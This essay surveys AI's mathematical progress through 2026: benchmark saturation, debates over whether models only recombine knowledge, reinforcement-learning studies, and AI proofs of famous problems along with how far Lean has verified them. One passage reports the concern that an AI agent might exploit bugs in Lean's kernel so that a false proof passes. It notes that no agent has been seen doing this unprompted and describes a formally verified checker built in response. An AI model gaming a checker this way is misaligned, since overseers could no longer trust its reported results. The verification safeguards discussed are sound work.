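For almost a year after GPT-4, the record on the index rose by only a third of a point, so in February 2024 it was reasonable to argue that language models had levelled off. Developers then began to train models to reason at length. Epoch calculates that since September 2024 the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, while the record for models without long reasoning has still risen by 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by the older method of training on more text, came out two months after o1 and scored five points lower.

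The timing doesn't fully fit this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Growth in METR's task lengths also sped up, by 40%, but in October 2024. Either something besides reasoning contributed, or Epoch's index is too noisy to date a change to within half a year. The second explanation is quite possible, since most scores have margins of error of two or three points.

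A steady rise doesn't rule out a ceiling here either, because the index's points have no natural size. But the table does show that one method slowed and another took over, as the third premise requires.

The premise has two weaknesses as a forecast. First, new methods have taken over from old ones only a few times, with a shift from larger training runs to reinforcement learning with long reasoning, and then to many agents working on one problem. Second, all of these methods use computing power, so the limits on spending that Ord describes would slow them all at once. A new method would be most valuable if it got more from the same computing power, but nobody can plan when one will be discovered.

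Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index, shows the newest high score as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That would be a gain of more than 11 points in the five months since June's 162.5, about twice the earlier pace. But Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models and tests, and the same chart puts GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in the table above. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from the refit.

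### What a full score means

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a test that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The problems are research-level, and a program can check the answers. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Aigazine lists 12.5% for GPT-5 and 29.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025, on a set of 48 problems, or 6 and 14 correct answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% and called the test saturated. Vellum, a software company, reproduces OpenAI's more exact figures: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Those percentages match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41.

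The early and late scores aren't directly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026. All models scored higher on the new version, while their ranking stayed similar, according to Digital Applied (2026). If a fifth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a mathematician who makes no mistakes scores 80%, so part of the rise since 2025 comes from corrections to the test. Vellum adds that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI's score should be discounted somewhat for that reason, but this access can't explain the 87.8% scored by a competitor without it.

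As with any saturated test, a score near 100% doesn't show whether the systems are still improving. Imagine a series of models in which each release triples the odds of solving a typical problem, the odds being the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from 5%, the scores are

$$5\%,\ 14\%,\ 32\%,\ 59\%,\ 81\%,\ 93\%,\ 97\%$$

Each release is three times better than the last, yet the score rises by 27 points in the middle of the series and by 5 at the end. An eighth release with the same improvement would gain less than 2 points. If the developers stopped making progress after the seventh, the score would stay at 97%. Someone who saw only the test scores could hardly tell whether progress had continued or stopped.

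Telling which case holds requires results from harder work. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project in 2024 to formalise a large part of the Fermat proof. The comparison overstates the model's advantage if it could build on definitions that his group had already written. Later in November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the company's latest model scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computer work, at less than a third of the cost.

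Both companies were describing their own products, so the Riemann proof, which outsiders checked, is better evidence that AI's ability in mathematics extended beyond what FrontierMath could measure. The proof came eleven weeks after the near-perfect score, from a model family that had missed five of the 41 problems in September.

### Mathematicians who expect AI to pass them

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes a forecast made in 2000 by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist. He predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of research and leave mathematicians free for the deeper ones, but thought it "unlikely to last for long". Such an age needs machines that are good enough to be useful but not good enough to take over, and machines that keep improving would soon be too good. He expected that during the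 next century computers would prove theorems well enough to transform pure mathematics completely.

In April 2026, a team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the golden age was now beginning. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem on which Gowers had spent considerable time. Gowers has been right about the direction, although his prediction for "the next century" gave him until 2100. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes how he went through AI's best-known results in September and explained why machines are suited to searching for examples. But the Riemann proof, two months later, was a general proof.

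Tsimerman expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon, partly because earlier predictions about its limits have proved wrong. When Understanding AI asked him about the view that AI would be poor at theory building, he replied that people had first said a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, and later that one that could win contests would never do research. The Decoder expressed similar doubt the same summer, when it said the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and carry a million-dollar prize each, were as far out of reach for AI as for people.

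Forecasters who named a ceiling clearly had no good way of finding one. Their failed predictions are weaker evidence that no ceiling exists, because they would have failed in the same way if the real ceiling had been one step higher, for instance just below theory building.

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress as Tsimerman, expects AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He told Understanding AI that people will supply new theories and frameworks, and AI will fill in the technical details. As AI gets stronger, he expects mathematicians to count more of their work as technical detail and move on. Jordan Ellenberg, another mathematician, described the same habit in 2014 and compared his colleagues to action heroes outrunning a fireball. Deng and Tsimerman disagree about whether people can stay ahead of AI, but both assume that it will keep improving.

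## The argument that AI only recombines existing knowledge

Deng expects people to go on supplying the new theories in mathematics. A common reason for expecting this is that AI can only rearrange what people have already written. Some people go a step further and argue that the gains must therefore end:

1. A language model learns from existing text.
2. What it produces is therefore a recombination of what that text contains.
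3. The useful combinations will eventually run out.
4. When they do, the gains will end.

The strong version of the argument is that language models can't produce anything new. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* states that models can only output text based on their training data, so they can't write about scientific breakthroughs that have yet to happen.

Whether this is true depends on the size of the pieces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, so almost every long answer is a new text. Proofs are also recombinations at this level, since each one arranges a few axioms and rules of inference in a new order. If the pieces are that small, the second premise is true but does not usefully limit discovery, because it is just as true of human mathematicians. It limits discovery only if the pieces are large, such as whole methods,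 concepts or theories.

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi sort AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Their main example of a counterexample is the one AI found to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. It was quick to check, but finding it required searching a huge number of possibilities, and the system seems to have combined that search with an intuition it acquired in training.

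For a new application of a known technique, they give the unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry that an OpenAI model disproved in May with ideas from algebraic number theory. They think an expert in that subject who went looking for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to look. (This result is a counterexample as well, so the two categories overlap.)

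Neither result needed an extensive new theory. Schneier and Rafi accept that noticing an unexpected connection is a form of creativity. But when they wrote, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they had not yet seen an AI system develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. They are confident that one eventually will, and they guess it will happen "sooner rather than later". So they accept something like the second premise as a description of AI in the summer of 2026, but they don't conclude that the gains will end.

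### Three kinds of creativity

*The Creative Mind* (1990), by the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which make the difference between the two versions more precise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity works within what she called a conceptual space, a way of thinking with its own rules, and finds things that the rules allow but nobody has noticed. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not think before.

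Geometry has examples of all three. Proving a new theorem about triangles from Euclid's axioms is exploration, and solving a geometry problem with number theory is combination. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky transformed geometry in the 1820s by giving up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and working out a geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

The strong version of the argument denies that AI can explore, combine or transform. Schneier and Rafi accept that it can explore and combine, and doubt only that it can yet transform.

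The line between recombination and transformation is hard to draw in practice. Bolyai's geometry can also be described as Euclid's other axioms combined with the denial of the parallel postulate, and many other transformations look like combinations once people understand them. Anyone who wants to call an AI result "mere recombination" can usually find the pieces afterwards. Tests in which researchers decide beforehand what counts as new are therefore better evidence than arguments about famous results.

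### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the text

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious way for a model to go beyond its training text, because a program scores the model's attempts, and those scores are information the text didn't contain. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start from human work, and researchers have disagreed since April 2025 about how much the scores add.

The dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent,

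$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model, which has learned only from text, solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60% on A and lowers it to zero on B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

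Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that across several families of open models, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens to hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, it had produced at least one sound argument. They concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the base models and don't go beyond them.

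Researchers at Nvidia came to the opposite conclusion a month later in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. (RLVR is the field's abbreviation for this kind of reinforcement learning.) Developers typically let a model try each training problem only eight times per round. If one of the eight attempts succeeds, *p* is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly solve the problem. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, and rare solutions to other problems disappear. Between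 the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the single-attempt score of the paper's model rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues found that this fall hid some gains. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A lower total is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new.

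*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with the hardest problems. The usual training method compares each attempt's mark with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, all the marks equal the average and the model learns nothing. Cai and colleagues gave their models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what they could solve, then trained the models by reinforcement learning, and did this for three rounds. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the crucial ideas came from the teacher's solutions, and no such solutions exist for unsolved problems.

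*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the dispute is partly about words. A model that gets each step of a 40-step proof right 80% of the time completes the proof about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises that figure to 95%, the model succeeds about once in eight. It has learned no new kind of step, yet a problem that was practically out of reach has become easy. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would produce the right argument. So a solution is only usefully "in" the base model if the model can produce it in a practical number of attempts.

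### Learning to combine

Related experiments test whether models can combine skills they learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) adapted Boden's three types of creativity to mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning on single skills, models often solved more than 69% of problems that used one of those skills, but they almost always failed when a problem required two together. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new strategy.

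Other training has worked better. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned sums and then reused them as parts of larger expressions whose shapes were not in the training data. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three linked problems from 46% to 74%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models also learned to handle longer chains, but only if earlier training had included some examples of two linked problems. Without those examples, they didn't improve at all, even though they had every skill the chains required.

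Models can learn to combine skills, at least when their training includes some combining. The results are much weaker on new strategies, which fits what Schneier and Rafi observed. All these experiments used open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, so they are a poor guide to how much the same kind of training can improve the best systems.

### Models that have never read the answer

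A more direct test is to withhold a discovery from a model and ask the model to make it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) took a step towards such a test in April with *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They have not reported a rediscovery, but they tested whether similar models, which had never read about digital computers, could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. With 100 attempts at each task, the models solved some, and larger ones did slightly better. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places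 along the alphabet and wrote the function that decodes it. The model only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but this suggests some grasp of what an inverse is.

Such a model is hard to build. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on scanned text with errors learned only 30% as much as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this only to 70%. Later knowledge also leaks into the training data through modern introductions and wrongly dated files. Their model picked up information about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945. Such leaks would make a success suspect. A failure would also be uninformative, because the model is small and even a modern model of its size would be unlikely to discover general relativity.

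*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether AI models could discover zero, a case small enough for the researchers to control completely. They trained models of up to 124 million parameters on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, but left out every sum in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The models then failed on sums such as 3 − 3. They could cope when the researchers left out a different digit, so the difficulty was particular to zero. They improved a great deal after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models first trained on ordinary English needed about half as many. Humans were slow too, taking more than 24 centuries to get from the Babylonian placeholder symbol to the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta's definition of zero as a number in 628.

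Another experiment tests judgement instead of invention. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. One of the five episodes paired Einstein's relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, no better than chance, with the names disguised. The researchers infer that it was recalling the history. That can't be the whole explanation, because they made up two of the episodes, and on those the model also scored higher with the names (83%) than without them (25%).

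Some writers think no amount of training will be enough. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries change the space of possible explanations, which neither generalising from data nor deducing consequences can do. It cites Tom Zahavy's *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), whose main example is Einstein. Newton's physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so Zahavy thinks Einstein's key idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, can't have come from compressing data. Zahavy also holds that language models lack the bodily experience that gives physical words their meaning. That lack is much less of a problem in pure mathematics. The argument about compressing data describes Einstein's discovery well, but it leaves open whether a machine could make such a discovery by other means.

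*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where no historical text can leak the answer. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran such a test on current AI systems in November. A program generated 80 simulated systems from 20 fields, and an AI agent could run experiments on each, up to a limit. In one, the agent observed two animal populations and had to work out that each lived on a hidden resource that the other used up. The agent passed if its final model could predict the results of experiments it had never seen, including interventions and much longer runs.

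GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24 each. On the 64 systems without built-in randomness, Astra solved 39, while older equation-fitting methods together solved 14. No model's training data contained the laws of these systems, so the strong version of the argument is false, unless "recombination" includes writing down a correct new law from one's own experiments.

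This test does not refute the weaker version of the argument. Ji and colleagues gave the agents a small language for writing their models, with a fixed list of components such as sines, exponentials and thresholds, and guaranteed that it could express the true law. The agents had to find hidden quantities but never had to invent a new kind of mathematics, so in Boden's terms they were exploring and combining. Even so, in 55% of failed attempts, the agent had collected enough data to fit the true law but had not thought of it.

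### New truths come with new errors

The strong version of the argument holds if every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made this assumption in a 2024 analysis of models that assign probabilities to statements. Under it, a model has practically no chance of producing a new truth, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

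Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replaced that assumption. They suppose that existing knowledge makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others, and they call these the frontier. If the statements a model picks from the frontier are true with average probability γ, then

$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected errors}} = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

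A model makes one discovery for every error at γ = 50%, and one for every 99 errors at γ = 1%. Safer guesses improve the ratio, but they stay closer to what people already know.

In experiments, researchers had models propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' training data ended. The models recovered some of those results. They made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once, which is a standard statistical sign that much is still unseen. Someone still had to separate the discoveries from the errors, a task that an economist had identified as the main constraint long before language models existed.

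### How many combinations there are

From *n* ideas one can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500, along with about 166 million triples. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) bases a theory of economic growth on such combinations. It compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get new ones. In its model, new ideas can be combined in turn, and growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn the many possible ideas into usable ones.

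To see how strong this limit is, suppose researchers start with 100 ideas, and 1% of all pairs give a useful new idea, which can then form pairs of its own. In one case, they test every new pair in each round, and in the other, they can test only 5,000.

| Round | Ideas, every pair tested | Ideas, 5,000 tests a round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 212 | 200 |
| 3 | 324 | 250 |
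| 4 | 624 | 300 |

Growth accelerates if researchers can test without limit. If they can run only a fixed number of tests each round, they gain 50 ideas a round, so the growth rate falls from 50% to 20% over the four rounds even though they never run out of pairs to test.

AI raises the number of tests, especially in mathematics. If researchers could suddenly test 50,000 pairs a round, they would follow the fast column for all four rounds. In the fifth, they would face 142,000 new pairs and from then on gain 500 ideas a round. A single increase in testing gives a burst of accelerating growth, then another slowdown at a higher level. For growth to last, testing capacity has to keep growing too. Noah Smith's loop from discoveries to income to computing would provide that added capacity.

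### Human technology as recombination

The economist Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that all technologies are combinations of earlier ones. A jet engine, for instance, joins a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and engineers already knew each in some form. In a simulation with Wolfgang Polak, Arthur began with one elementary logic circuit, combined circuits at random and kept any that performed a useful function. Over time the program produced circuits that could add binary numbers. When the researchers removed the simpler functions from the list of useful ones, the complicated circuits no longer appeared, because the program needed those intermediate steps to reach them.

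Arthur also identified a second source of new technology, the discovery of natural phenomena that people can use. Rearranging telegraph parts would not have produced radio without the discovery of electromagnetic waves.

Hyejin Youn and colleagues tested the combinational view on American patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015). The patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. New codes became much rarer over time, but inventors kept producing new combinations of codes at a steady rate relative to the number of patents. Invention therefore continued even as new technologies appeared less often. But patent counts don't measure value, so the study can't show whether the later combinations were as useful as the earlier ones.

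A more general objection to this counting is that most combinations are worthless. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that inventing means avoiding the useless combinations and making the few useful ones. Terence Tao made a similar point about AI in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

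To put the objection in numbers, suppose the value of each combination is a random draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that high values are rare. The best of *N* draws is worth about ln *N* + 0.58 on average. Testing 499,500 pairs instead of 4,950 raises that average from 9.1 to 13.7, so about 100 times as many tests improve the best result by only about 50%.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) showed how growth could continue despite such poor returns. If ideas can combine in groups of any size, *n* ideas allow 2^*n* combinations, and the best of them is worth about 0.69*n*, so its value grows exponentially if the number of ideas does. But 100 ideas allow about 10^30 combinations, far more than any computer can test, so researchers, human or artificial, would have to guess well which ones to try. The intuition that Schneier and Rafi attribute to AI therefore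 matters more than the speed of its search.

### What could run out

Even if AI only explores and combines existing ideas, one source of discoveries it could plausibly exhaust is the connections people missed because nobody knew both subjects well enough. These accumulated over many decades as researchers specialised. The unit-distance result came from such a connection. A system that has read the literature of every field may find the best of those that remain within a few years, in which case the gain would be a one-off.

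How long the gains last depends on how many further results each new one makes possible. If each result leads to *b* more on average, and *b* is below 1, a first batch of *N* results leads to *N*/(1 − *b*) in total. A batch of 400 would lead to 800 results at *b* = 0.5 and 4,000 at *b* = 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The claim that AI only recombines existing knowledge doesn't determine *b*. Ji and colleagues found that agents holding a correct law for one system solved a related system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. Earlier discoveries can therefore make later ones easier for AI, but this doesn't show whether *b* is above or below 1 in mathematics.

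The weaker version of the argument supports a levelling off if AI never learns to build new frameworks and doesn't help people build them faster. New frameworks would then arrive at the same pace as before AI. AI would work out the consequences of each one in months instead of decades, and then everyone would have to wait for the next. Schneier and Rafi expect AI to learn to build new frameworks. It will probably also help people build them faster, because a mathematician who can test a conjecture in an afternoon will find out much sooner whether the concept behind it is any good.

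## What AI systems proved in mathematics in 2025 and 2026, and how far it has been checked

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the olympiad gold medals of July 2025. In that time, AI companies moved from problems whose answers the examiners already had to problems that nobody had solved. Checking therefore became much harder, and it has barely begun for many of the later claims.

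At the olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's markers graded Gemini's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers.

The next target was the collection of more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about.

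Real solutions followed in early 2026. Typically, a person picked a problem from Bloom's list, a general model such as GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, translated it into Lean. Terence Tao called these results "cheap wins". Many of the problems had received little attention, so a model that could try hundreds was likely to find some easy ones. The Lean proofs made the results trustworthy, but the results didn't show that AI could settle a question that specialists had spent years on. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May was the first result to show that.

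### Ten results and a Millennium problem

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. One result sets new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space. Another constructs a non-sofic group, an infinite system of symmetries that finite permutations can't approximate. Mathematicians hadn't known whether such groups existed.

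An internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced the arguments. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens used to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 a problem. It called the ten solutions "a selection", so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a more famous result. It claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems set by the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation. The equations describe the velocity *u* and pressure *p* of a fluid:

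$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

The term (*u*·∇)*u* represents the flow carrying itself along, which can concentrate motion in a small region. The term *ν*Δ*u* represents internal friction, which spreads the motion out, and *f* is any outside force. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether this concentration can overcome the friction and make the velocity grow without bound in a finite time.

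OpenAI's proof describes a flow that breaks down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 agents for 88 hours and that its researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity, and adds that the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts on the subject. But the agents didn't work entirely alone, because someone had to recognise which ideas were worth passing on.

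OpenAI had started working on the problem after hearing that others were working on something similar. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge posted papers on the breakdown of fluid equations the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI says it saw none of their work. But even a rumour of progress is useful, because it suggests that a problem has become solvable and is worth spending a lot on computing.

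All these results rely on an outside force. Under the official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, a breakdown under a smooth force counts as a solution. The case with no force is harder because the flow has to break down on its own. Three days after OpenAI's claim, the institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize.

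### What a Lean check guarantees

When Anders Hansen's team reported on 6 October that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and Lean code don't match, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, the code supports the theorem, but no program has checked the argument in the paper. Someone studying that argument to learn how the flow breaks down could be relying on a proof with a gap, even though the theorem is true.

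Kevin Buzzard's post on the subject, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out what to ask before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarises his four questions:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

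Buzzard illustrates the first with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a theorem is about a whole number that is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists.

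A formal statement is easier to check when experts have already defined more of its terms in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes one line, while stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, requires more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The start-up Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the objects in the theorem's statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

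Compiling can also be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He needed a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent him.

For the third question, a checker compares the final theorem with the intended statement and lists the axioms its proof uses. The list is needed because Lean lets users declare any claim as an axiom without proving it. A legitimate proof normally relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

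The fourth question became more pressing in 2026. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs, which led to a short burst of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. People began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

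Lean's logic is a smaller worry. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that translates the kind of logic Lean uses into ordinary set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a serious problem for mathematics well beyond Lean.

In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years of review, a panel of twelve referees was only 99% sure the proof was correct. The formal proof that removed the doubt ran to roughly 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human labour, whereas Anthropic's Fermat proof is 26 times as long and took 11 days.

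### The October release

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of 6 October are much harder to assess than a single proof. Besides full solutions, the company claimed special cases for 27% of the 372 groups, according to Leech and colleagues. Within four days it had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

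Seventeen faulty papers out of 722 is 2.4%, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because it depends on how much of the collection people had read in four days. The true rate could be considerably higher even if OpenAI reviewed the papers carefully. For example, if a model proved 9% of 4,000 problems and wrote wrong proofs that passed the company's review for 2% of the others, the company would publish 360 correct results and 73 wrong ones, an error rate of about 17%.

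A Lean proof of the right statement removes nearly all of that risk, but many of the October papers don't have one. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were finished.

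By 12 November, nobody had systematically applied Buzzard's tests to the rest of the code, though he knew of no reason to expect failures. Most of the October results are therefore probably right but not independently confirmed. Those whose Lean code states the main theorem deserve more confidence.

### Kakeya, algorithms and the late-November papers

On 26 October, OpenAI announced two more proofs that outsiders could read. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which is about shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero volume, but the conjecture says that its dimension, in a precise technical sense, must still equal that of the space around it. People had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof in any number of dimensions.

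The other result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The best known methods for a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables take about 1.3^*n* steps in the worst case. Under the hypothesis, better methods can't bring the 1.3 arbitrarily close to 1. Most computer scientists believed the hypothesis and had built other results on it, so an error in the disproof would be less surprising than one in a proof of something they expected. OpenAI released the model's output on both problems so that experts could begin to study it, but kept private its proof of a third claim, about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics.

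On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes that removes the outside force. If the paper is right, the equations allow a calm fluid to reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate (a file of computed values) that the two had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

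Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture of 1979, known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

$$\det = ad - bc, \qquad \text{perm} = ad + bc$$

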